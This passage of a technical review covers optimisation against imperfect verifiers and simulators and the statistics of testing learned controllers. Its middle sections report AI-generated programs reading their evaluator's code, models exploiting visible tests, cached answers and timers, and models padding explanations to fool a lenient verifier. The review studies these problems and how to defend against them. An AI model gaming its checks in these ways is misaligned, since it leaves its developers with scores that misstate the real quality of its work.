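Nearly all of these verifiers are programs. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. A laboratory that could test ten attempts a day would need about seven years to test TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts.

One way around this is to score attempts against existing measurements. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the protein shell of the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Changing the shell can affect whether the virus forms and which tissues it enters. The system combines a fixed language model with tools for coding and search, and works on four tasks: predicting whether a variant is viable, predicting which tissues it targets, reconstructing its structure and designing new variants. A hidden verifier scores attempts against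 withheld experimental measurements of how well variants performed. It disqualifies any attempt that shows signs that the system had access to the answers.

Wang and colleagues report results 7% better than the best published ones across the four tasks. Laboratories took the measurements from real viruses before the search began. Such stored data can confirm predictions only about variants that somebody has already tested, so a new design needs a new experiment. Fitness in a laboratory test is also only a stand-in for whether a therapy works in a patient.

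### Cost, transfer and dependence on the verifier

Cai and colleagues trained each of their models in one to two days on eight high-end graphics chips. After that, the only cost of a new solver is generating the program's text. TTT-Discover costs about $500 for each new problem. A search is therefore usually cheaper for a single problem, while training a reusable model makes sense if many similar problems will follow. With AlphaEvolve, scoring the candidate programs may cost more than running the language model. Scoring a thousand candidates at 100 hours each would take 100,000 hours of computing time.

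The approaches also differ in what carries over to the next problem. Training can change how the model approaches related tasks, as it did for some of the unseen equations, but the effect can be negative, as it was for the largest solver-writing model. After an AlphaEvolve search, engineers can reuse only the product, such as a scheduling rule or a search program. *HarnessTTT* points out that systems with a fixed model have to work out how best to search each time they start a new task. The notes in Liu and colleagues' system might be reusable on related problems, but their experiments did not test this.

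Both mechanisms depend on a verifier that scores a slightly better answer above a slightly worse one, and both can exploit its mistakes. They also optimise only what the verifier checks. The organisers of the chip-code competition noted that TTT-Discover's winning code stores intermediate values at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause numerical problems in a full application.

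The main difference between the two mechanisms is that a search returns a solution the verifier has already scored, while a trained model may have no verifier when somebody uses it. An engineer who asks the 7-billion-parameter model to solve a new equation has no reference solution to check the answer against, and even on familiar equations about a third of the model's programs miss the 1% target. The engineer can still check whether the program runs, how large the residual is, and whether the answer converges as the grid gets finer. The best-of-eight figures are harder to obtain in practice, because somebody has to identify which of the eight programs is right.

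## How optimisation exploits errors in simulators and checks

A search that returns its highest-scoring candidate tends to return one whose score is too high. Some scores are too high by chance, and others because the simulator or verifier leaves something out. The more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to come across these errors.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a simulator estimates the efficiency of pump designs that are all, in truth, 70% efficient. Its errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best score still rises with the number of designs:

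| Designs scored | Expected best score | True efficiency of that design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.1% | 70% |
| 100 | 75.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 77.7% | 70% |

The selected pump is no better than the others and was selected only because its error was the most favourable. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect, the *optimizer's curse*, in 2006.

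Real designs also differ in quality, so part of a high score is deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement for the best of $K$ candidates:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (about 2.5 for 100 draws). If the pumps' true efficiencies also have a standard deviation of 2 points, $\sigma$ is 2.8 and $h^2$ is 0.5. The best of 100 designs then scores about 77.1% but is really about 73.5% efficient, so about half of the apparent gain is real.

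A search that improves one design step by step can even make it worse. With the same random errors, a change that lowers efficiency by 2 points looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 3 points, so the search records an average gain of about 1 point when efficiency has actually fallen by 2.

Scoring the selected pump again gives an unbiased estimate, provided the new error is independent of the old one. But a deterministic simulator makes the same error every time. Its errors may also follow a pattern. If it overrates every design with thin blades, for example, a search can produce more and more of them.

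*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers used with language models and concludes that whether a system can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of these studies, researchers reversed the verifier's verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and the model still scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. However, random errors can also be harmful. A different model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

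A surrogate model can be accurate on past data and still be badly wrong about the option it recommends. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which an accurate, well-calibrated model selects an option with a large predicted benefit but no real benefit. The optimiser moves into a region with little data, where the model is least reliable. Splitting the data into fitting and testing sets does not prevent this, because neither set contains much data from that region.

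### Checks that cover only part of the aim

Reward hacking includes several different problems, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should not pool them into one rate. The remedy also depends on the problem. If a verifier tests only one of several requirements, engineers can add tests for the others. If a simulator omits a physical effect, they need a better simulator or a measurement. If a program can access its own evaluator, they need to separate the two.

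Many verifiers test a *necessary condition*, which every good answer meets but some bad ones meet too. Some problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* had conditions that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. The verifier checked these conditions only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between them. In another AlphaEvolve project, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the most time-consuming task was revising the scoring and other design choices until they matched the intended mathematical goal.

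Software tests have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Even a proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

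### Genetic circuits and a cheap simulator

*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measures how much quality an engineer loses by trusting a simulator that needs little computation. The engineer is designing genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a living cell compute a logical function, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are both present. Engineers build these circuits from *gates*, genetic parts whose individual behaviour laboratories have already measured. Each design in the study is a choice of three or four gates for a fixed wiring plan.

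A verifier can check that a circuit's wiring computes the right function, but it gives all valid designs with the same wiring the same score. A simulator that uses little compute ranks these designs by how far apart the circuit's "on" and "off" outputs are in an average cell. More detailed reference calculations cover variation between cells, the circuit's burden on cell growth, and its response speed.

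*Fidelity regret* is the best reference score available minus the reference score of the design that the cheap simulator ranks first:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{d} s_{\text{ref}}(d) - s_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{cheap}})$$

Flynn divides the regret by the range of reference scores, so 0 means that the design selected using the fast simulator was the best and 1 means that it was the worst. There were only 21,362 designs, so Flynn could score all of them and calculate the regret exactly.

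The mean normalised regret was 0.369 over 72 combinations of gate library, wiring plan and reference measure. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only 6. Choosing at random among the valid designs would give an expected regret of 0.541, so the low-compute simulator was useful overall, but much less so for some properties than for others. For one yeast library, the mean regret was 0.113 for a measure of output quality across individual cells and 0.801 for growth burden. The low-compute simulator does not represent growth, and its ranking of the gates correlated little with their measured burden in any of the five libraries.

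Some of this regret comes from a difference in aims. An engineer who wanted only well-separated outputs would not count growth burden as a loss, but a circuit that slows its host's growth too much has little practical use.

### When more search helps and when it hurts

Flynn showed with a matched control that more optimisation is not harmful in itself. Language models proposed designs for a three-gate yeast circuit, and the low-compute simulator selected among them. Flynn then scored the same selected designs against two references.

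More search brought the selected designs closer to the one ranked highest by the low-compute simulator. Measured on growth burden, that design was poor, with a regret of 0.771, and the regret of the selected designs rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as search increased. Measured on the separation of outputs across individual cells, the same design was the best, and the regret of the selected designs fell from 0.313 to 0.199. The proposals and selections were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the references.

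In a broader set of tests, regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742 over five rounds when the language model was given the simulator's score and revised its design. Regret did not clearly rise when the model proposed designs independently and the simulator's score was used to pick the best. However, regret in those runs was between 0.78 and 0.90, so the result does not show that independent sampling is safe.

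A stronger optimiser may also find a simulator's errors more reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the low-compute simulator's top design in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's designs had 0.053 more regret than Haiku's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.105, so the true difference could be negligible.

The reference scores combine measurements of individual gates. Nobody built and measured the whole circuits, so these scores could be wrong about how gates behave together. The main results ignore the order of the gates. When Flynn tested every possible order in eight cases, regret remained positive in all of them but changed by 0.273 on average, and in the worst case it fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one circuit. The language models' weights were fixed, so the study does not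 measure what happens when a model trains on the proxy score.

### Scores that leave out physical conditions

*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when language models ran simulated optical experiments, such as shaping a laser beam or measuring a surface in three dimensions. At each step, the model chose the next measurement or adjustment. Xu and colleagues compared the change in the score with the change in actual performance, which they calculated from a reference the model never saw.

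When the model received only a score, 23.6–39.0% of its decisions raised the score without improving the experiment. This count includes only increases larger than the score's normal variation between repeated tests, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. When the model also received physical diagnostics, such as the amount of light outside the target area, the share fell to 0.9–1.9%. As a control, Xu and colleagues gave some models meaningless numbers in the same format as the diagnostics. Models with the real diagnostics reached and held their targets in 76% of problems, compared with at most 60% for the control and three other strategies.

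This is good evidence that a single score can hide information the system needs. But the team made the comparison in simulators and then transferred only selected procedures to real instruments.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Some robot developers replace a hand-written reward with a model that scores camera images. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested one called Robometer on a simulated robot that had to open the middle of several drawers. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points:

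| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, little better than chance. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss this and see an improvement. A common accuracy test would also miss it. Robometer would pass because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognise.

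Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for light optimisation, in which training penalises departures from the initial policy:

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \bar r_c - \bar r$$

Here $p(c)$ is the frequency of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ is its mean reward, $\bar r$ is the mean reward over all attempts, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above average, even if a better outcome scores higher. The mean reward was 0.32 over all attempts, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.64 for successes, so both of these outcomes became more common and attempts that achieved little became rarer.

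To correct the images, the team reset the drawers not mentioned in the instruction to their original positions in the simulator, rendered the scene again and gave the new images to Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. On a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures also rose after training with Robometer, from 8.3% to 24.2%, but only to 10.8% with the corrected images. The correction requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it would not work for training done entirely on hardware.

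### Programs that exploit their evaluator

A generated program can interfere with the process that scores it. Sakarvadia and colleagues found an example in a task that asked for an algorithm to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Some programs located the evaluator's code and tried to use it to test several answers and return the best, a shortcut that would not exist in ordinary use.

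The score was $1/(1+\text{cost})$, with the cost in dollars. Genuine algorithms scored at most about 0.01, a cost of roughly $99, while those that used the shortcut typically scored above 0.015, a cost below about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the programs, then excluded every result above 0.015. This filter is sensible for removing implausibly good scores, but it would miss a program that used the shortcut and gained only a little.

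*EvalSafetyGap* lists related cases from METR, a group that tests AI models, in which models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their code. It also cites a test in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that training can encourage this behaviour, but a comparison within one model family cannot show how general the effect is.

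The direct remedy is to block the program's access to the evaluator's code, answers and timer. Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of tasks, tightening the evaluation software reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering genuine success. But blocking access does not stop a program from exploiting errors in the simulator itself.

### Re-scoring the best candidates

The simplest remedy for a cheap simulator is to score its best candidates again with a better one. Flynn tested a rule that reserves 34% of the computing budget for this purpose. The comparison used *excess regret*, the regret above the lowest achievable in each case on the same budget:

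| Use of the budget | Mean excess regret |
|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Reference simulator only | 0.034 |
| Cheap simulator, then re-scoring | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat the fast simulator alone in 330 of 360 cases. It beat the reference simulator alone in 161 cases, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so most of the benefit comes from using the reference simulator. Flynn chose the 34% share using the same data that was used to evaluate it, and no separate gate library was available for a fair test.

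Using only the better simulator can fail if it requires too much computation. One evaluation of variation between individual cells took as much computation as 67 evaluations with the faster simulator. In a separate experiment, the budget allowed only about 32 evaluations of this kind, too few for the search to make progress, and for one library the results were worse than with the faster simulator.

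Re-scoring can only choose among designs that the fast simulator has already ranked highly. If the fast simulator ranks all the good designs near the bottom, the better simulator never scores them. Re-scoring a few designs from elsewhere in the ranking as well would help to reveal this problem.

### Hidden tests and several verifiers

Hidden test cases prevent a program from memorising the answers, which is why Cai and colleagues used them for their equation solvers. More tests can also expose weak solutions. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, increasing the number of tests for a coding benchmark 80-fold reduced models' pass rates by up to 19–29%. But the new tests have to be correct. In another study, 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair a benchmark rejected the known correct answer.

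Hidden tests become less useful if developers keep using the results to choose between candidates, because the search then starts to favour candidates that score well on those tests by chance too. Hidden tests also cannot reveal an effect that is missing from the simulator they rely on, however many cases they include.

A second verifier helps most when it makes different errors from the first. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (Minot, Friedensohn and Weber, 2026) used one protein-structure predictor to guide a search for nanobodies, small antibody fragments that bind to a target, and another to test the results. For one target, the search could use any of six frameworks, the fixed part of the molecule that holds the binding loops. A framework that the first predictor scored highly received 53% of the search effort, but none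 of the resulting designs passed the second predictor's test.

Despite this waste, the search still produced nearly five times as many passing designs per hour of computing as unguided generation. A more cautious method used the second predictor after each round to drop the worse half of the frameworks. It was less prone to this error, but its gain was only 2.4–3.1 times. Its final test was also less independent, because the second predictor had already influenced the search. Neither method included a laboratory test, so an error shared by both predictors would have gone unnoticed.

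Using several verifiers can also give a false sense of agreement. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine advanced language models acted as judges. The models' errors were so similar that their nine votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

### Conservative scores and learned corrections

Another idea is to run several versions of a simulator and favour designs that do well even in the pessimistic ones. Flynn tried this by varying the low-compute simulator's parameters. Of 608 selections, 61 had lower regret than the ordinary choice, 137 had higher regret and 410 had the same.

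The method relies on the versions disagreeing about designs that are worse than they look. Here the correlation between disagreement and the true shortfall was only about 0.09. All the versions left out the same physical effects, so they could agree and still be wrong. An ensemble of simulators with different physics might do better, but Flynn did not test one.

Flynn also trained a model to predict the difference between the fast simulator's scores and the reference scores. For quality across individual cells, it explained 52–97% of the variation among randomly chosen designs, but typically only 21% among the designs that a search returned, because the search had moved to designs unlike most of those in the training data. The correction worked better for growth burden, where the typical figure was 74%. Using the correction as a reward for growth burden recovered 77% of the avoidable regret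 in the yeast library, but in an *E. coli* library the final designs were still worse than the one the fast simulator scored highest.

### Testing the check before training

Engineers can look for exploitable errors before they start to optimise. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that explain why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. The rules were simple enough for the team to calculate exactly which facts mattered, so they could train a model with a flawed verifier while measuring the model's true score.

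One verifier checked only whether the facts in an explanation were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to list unnecessary facts, for example eight when only three mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The model did not exploit verifiers with random errors in this way, but heavy noise did about as much damage, leaving true scores of 0.64–0.68.

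Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were generally too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The loss from the overgenerous verifier was 0.218 in the original experiments and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with different software, and the team could not explain the difference.

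Luo and colleagues propose a similar check for robots. They run the untrained policy, label its failures, and compare the mean reward for wrong-object failures with the mean reward for the attempts those failures could replace. This comparison correctly predicted whether such failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check needs only a few hundred labelled attempts, but someone has to think of a failure before they can label it.

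## How much testing shows that a controller is reliable

A high average reward can hide rare failures. Suppose a risky landing policy crashes on one landing in 100, earning nothing, and earns 100 points on each of the others. A safer policy never crashes and earns 95 points every time. The risky policy has the higher average, 99 against 95, but few passengers would choose it. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the reward, because an average lets many small gains outweigh one serious failure.

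### Landing policies that score well and land badly

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, trained policies to land a simulated vehicle in two dimensions. They counted a landing as safe only if it met six conditions: the position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch at touchdown had to be within set limits, and each of the two legs had to touch the ground. A policy that meets each condition 99% of the time can land unsafely in 1% to 6% of cases, depending on how often violations occur in the same landing.

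One study saved a copy of a landing policy after every million training steps and tested each copy under random starting conditions and disturbances. The reward generally rose during training, but the share of safe landings went up and down. It was 90% after 2 million steps, 79% after 4 million, 94% after 7 million, 87% after 8 million and 96% after 10 million. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since each figure is based on about 100 landings. Some individual runs with high rewards also ended in unsafe landings.

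Jiang and Yang wanted to approve only policies that land safely at least 95% of the time. The observed rate is a poor test of this, because 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give 100%. They instead calculate the probability that the true rate $p$ is high enough. Before any tests, they treat every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ safe landings and $f$ unsafe ones, Bayes' rule gives

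$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+f), \qquad q = P(p \ge 0.95 \mid \text{data})$$

They approve the policy if $q$ is at least 0.95, reject it if $q$ is at most 0.05, and otherwise continue testing, with a minimum of 30 landings and a maximum of 100. After 100 landings, the rule works out as follows:

| Safe landings out of 100 | Probability that the true rate is at least 95% | Decision |
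|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.24 | Undecided |
| 96 | 0.57 | Undecided |
| 98 | 0.89 | Undecided |
| 99 | 0.96 | Approve |

The Bayesian rule neither approved nor rejected the policy with 10 million training steps. That policy landed safely about 96% of the time, which would have been enough for approval if the observed rate were simply compared with 95%. The rule approved only one of the twelve policies tested, which was trained with a different algorithm and landed safely 99% of the time.

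The rule can also approve a policy early, after 58 landings without a failure or after 92 with one. A policy whose true rate of safe landings is just under 95% has about a 5% chance of passing at 58 landings and about an 8% chance of passing by 92. Jiang and Yang leave a large-scale check of such false approvals to future work. Their threshold is also lenient for a real aircraft, since it allows one unsafe landing in 20.

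### What a clean record supports

A simpler calculation applies when a controller has not failed at all. If it fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

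A controller that fails in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and a controller with a higher failure rate has an even smaller chance. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. They do not support the claim that it is below 0.1%, because a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs on average still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

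For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials, and the bound after $T$ hours without a failure is about $3/T$ failures per hour. A learned controller at the Yokkaichi chemical plant ran for 840 hours. If nobody had to take over in that time, the bound is about one takeover per 280 hours, which still allows up to about 30 a year, provided conditions stay the same.

Ten discharges without a failure, roughly the record of the vertical-position policy on EXL-50U, rule out only failure rates above 26%. (The $3/n$ approximation gives 30%, but it is less accurate for so few trials.) Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible in a simulator but not on a tokamak. If one trial fails, the bound rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so showing the same reliability takes more trials.

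### What breaks the calculation

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a drone that always crashes in strong wind and never otherwise might be tested where strong wind affects 1% of flights. A hundred test flights would have a 37% chance of including no strong wind, and therefore no crashes. The resulting bound of 3% would be correct for that place, but on a coast where strong wind affects 20% of flights, the crash rate would be 20%.

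Conditions at a single site also change over time. The DIII-D tokamak has had several upgrades in the past decade or so, and Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* that operators cannot reproduce old discharges by repeating the same commands. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that deep reinforcement learning has mostly succeeded where the environment changes little and the system can practise extensively, there or in an accurate simulator. They focus mainly on systems that interact with people, such as health apps, whose users may be quite different a few years later from the group on which a policy was tested.

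Trials may also depend on each other. If a controller fails only when a certain sensor has drifted, and the sensor stays accurate all week, the 168 hours of that week are closer to one trial than to 168.

Choosing the best of many policies also weakens the evidence. Under the landing rule, twelve policies with true success rates just under 95% would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one approval. The risk in Jiang and Yang's study was smaller because most of their policies had success rates clearly below 95%. Testing the chosen policy again and counting only the new trials fixes the problem.

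### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests mostly sample ordinary conditions, and they can leave gaps. If ten random tests are spread over ten equally likely ranges of altitude, between three and four of the ranges will be empty on average. In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2022) used *Latin hypercube sampling* to avoid such gaps when testing a policy that guides a high-speed aircraft through an emergency descent. The method divides each uncertain quantity, such as altitude or speed, into as many equally likely ranges as there are tests and draws one value from each range. This covers each quantity evenly, but not every combination. Three quantities with ten ranges each have 1,000 combinations, and ten tests cover only ten of them.

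A stress test goes further by concentrating on difficult conditions. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted a method of hazard analysis from systems engineering to learned policies. They divide a mission into phases, list the ways an action could be unsafe in each phase (missing, mistimed, too weak or too strong, or wrong for the situation), and then add disturbances such as sensor noise, delay, fog and wind. In their example, a simulated delivery drone had to fly around a tree. The table gives its success rate, which is consistent with 20 flights at each wind speed, and the range of true success rates that such a result supports:

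| Wind speed | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |

The drone clearly does worse in 9 m/s wind than in still air, but the further drop in its success rate at 18 m/s could be chance. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe in wind of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles are like those in training. Twenty flights are too few to support that conclusion, since the true failure rate at 4.5 m/s could be as high as 25%. In still air, the drone reached its goal every time but sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, which the success rate doesn't reflect.

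A failure rate from a stress test differs from the rate to expect in normal use. To estimate the rate in normal use, engineers have to weight the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. If the wind reached 9 m/s on 2% of flights, a 45% failure rate in that wind would add 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate.

### The Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process

The same team built stress tests into a wider procedure for deciding whether a policy is fit for a safety-critical system. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, combine standard disturbance tests, statistical bounds on robustness and an analysis of how the policy fails. Slides for an earlier presentation, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, set out seven steps:

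1. Write the requirements.
2. Build the algorithm and the simulator.
3. Define the reward, the costs and the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate it under disturbances.
6. Compare it with policies from other algorithms and decide which qualify.
7. Integrate it into the full system, where use will produce new requirements.

In a simulated drone landing, failure rates rose by up to 60% when several disturbances acted together and training had not prepared the policy for them. Testing disturbances one at a time can miss these failures. A drone may cope with a gust of wind or a delayed position reading, but not both at once.

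Engineers can also use the tests to decide what to change. After the team added wind to the training of the obstacle-avoiding drone, its success rate rose from 55% to 95% in the same test. But the team had trained the policy for a weakness they already knew about, so the result provides little evidence of how it would handle disturbances they had not thought of.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their hazard analysis may miss some dangerous scenarios, including rare ones, and that it assumes the simulator is accurate. People still have to divide the mission into phases. The tests cover only the cases that somebody runs, unlike a formal proof, which can cover every state in a mathematical model. The process is therefore better at showing where a policy should not operate than how rarely it will fail elsewhere.

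### Estimating a policy from recorded data

Where live trials are expensive, engineers can try to estimate how a new policy would perform from records of the old controller. One method gives more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

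Here $G_i$ is the return of run $i$, $\mu$ is the old policy and $\pi$ is the new one. The ratios multiply, so the weights can become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten recorded actions, that run has a weight of 1,024, and a few such runs can largely determine the estimate. If the old policy never took a certain action, no weighting can recover what would have happened if it had.

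*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at two cooling plants. The team had less than a year of records from a rule-based controller that often made the same choices. A neural network trained on these records predicted energy use well, but often by ignoring the actions and relying only on the state of the plant, which made it useless for choosing between actions. The team discovered this by changing one input at a time, such as a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5°F, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what cooling engineers expected. They came to prefer training data from the learned controller, which had tried a wider range of actions.

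Another method is to fit a model of the system to the records and run the new policy in it. This works best when the policy acts much like the old controller, since a fitted model is least reliable where the records contain little data.

### RL4F, a fusion benchmark without a tokamak

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitted model to compare learning methods. The reference model in its benchmark, RL4F, consists of 25 neural networks trained on about 18,000 past discharges at DIII-D. The team replayed recorded heating and fuelling commands in this model to produce 5,882 synthetic discharges. Twelve methods learned from 5,282 of these, and the team used another 300 for tuning. Each trained policy then controlled the reference model from the starting conditions of the remaining 300. The policy had to make the plasma's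 rotation, density, temperature or pressure follow a target at 33 points between the core and the edge.

The best method in each task was one that learned its own model of the plasma from the synthetic data, but no single method was best in every task. RAMBO, which trains against a deliberately pessimistic model, had the lowest error for rotation, but its density error was more than twice the lowest and its temperature error more than three times the lowest. An expanded version with six tasks has been accepted for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, according to 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

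The reference model's accuracy limits how much these results show about a real plasma. On real discharges outside its training data, the model explained 89% of the variation in the main component of the pressure profile, but only 45% for rotation and 46% for density. A new model that the team trained on the synthetic discharges explained 98% for pressure, 91% for rotation and 85% for density in synthetic test data. The synthetic plasma is therefore much easier to predict than the real one, and a method can do well in RL4F by learning the reference model's mistakes. Bao and colleagues say that the benchmark does not replace tests on a real device.

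The rankings also depend on the set-up. Sonker and colleagues compared many of the same methods on rotation control, using a similar model of DIII-D:

| Method | Rank in Sonker and colleagues (of 13) | Rank in RL4F (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 4 |
| MOBILE | 3 | 12 |
| RAMBO | 5 | 1 |
| COMBO | 7 | 2 |
| MOPO | 12 | 3 |

The two studies' results may differ for several reasons. Sonker and colleagues trained on real records and tested on only three discharges, all from one session. Their version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also trained in the same set of networks later used to score it, while in RL4F each method had to build its own model. Neither study isolates the cause, so an engineer should be wary of choosing a method based on one such ranking.

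Sonker and colleagues then ran their PPO policy on DIII-D. In the discharge they describe, the plasma's rotation followed changes in the target but stayed some distance from it, and the policy tracked the target noticeably better in simulation. They mainly blame the live rotation estimates, which are noisier than the smoothed ones used in training. At one point the rotation near the core jumped for no clear reason, then returned towards the target on its own. The experiment shows that the policy can run on the machine and respond sensibly, but a single discharge with no other controller for comparison is almost no evidence of reliability.

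### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random parameters and explores at random, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another. For example, Gu and colleagues trained 50 policies for the Industrial Benchmark, and some converged to bad solutions. Rawat warns that small implementation choices can determine whether training converges, and that it can converge to a poor policy without warning.

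An engineer who plans to install one policy needs many tests of that policy. A researcher who claims that one algorithm is better than another needs to train several policies with each, because further tests of the same policy cannot show what a new training run would produce. Suppose five runs yield success rates of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 60%. The highest is 99%, the median is 97% and the mean is 90%, and each gives a different impression. With so few runs, it is best to report all five results, along with the code, the settings and the random seeds (the numbers that make a run repeatable).

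In RL4F, Bao and colleagues tested each policy ten times on each of the 300 test discharges and took the small standard errors as a sign that the differences between methods are systematic. But those repetitions vary the test, not the training. The standard errors may also be too small. For RAMBO's rotation error, they range from 0.08 to 0.28 at individual points in the plasma but fall to 0.03 for the average over all points. A drop that large would be plausible if the points were independent, but values at neighbouring points in a plasma tend to rise and fall together. RAMBO's lead over COMBO, 8.03 against 8.09, is too small to mean much.

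### Choosing a fair baseline

The size of an improvement depends on what the new policy is compared with. RAMBO's rotation error in RL4F was 55% lower than that of a policy trained to imitate the recorded commands, 39% lower than that of the best method that does not use a learned model, 14% lower than PPO's and less than 1% lower than COMBO's. A paper that reported only the first figure would be accurate but would make RAMBO look far more impressive than one that reported all four. The benchmark doesn't include a conventional controller, so none of these figures shows whether RAMBO would beat one.

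A fair baseline has the same sensors and limits as the learned policy, faces the same conditions and gets a similar amount of tuning. An exact solution is an even better baseline when one is available. Raz and colleagues compared their descent policy with a trajectory from optimal control theory, which the policy followed closely but not exactly. In Rawat's simulations, dynamic programming generally matched or beat reinforcement learning on problems small enough to solve exactly. Reinforcement learning is therefore most useful when no exact solution is available, which is also when a fair baseline is hardest to find.

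### Live trials at two cooling plants

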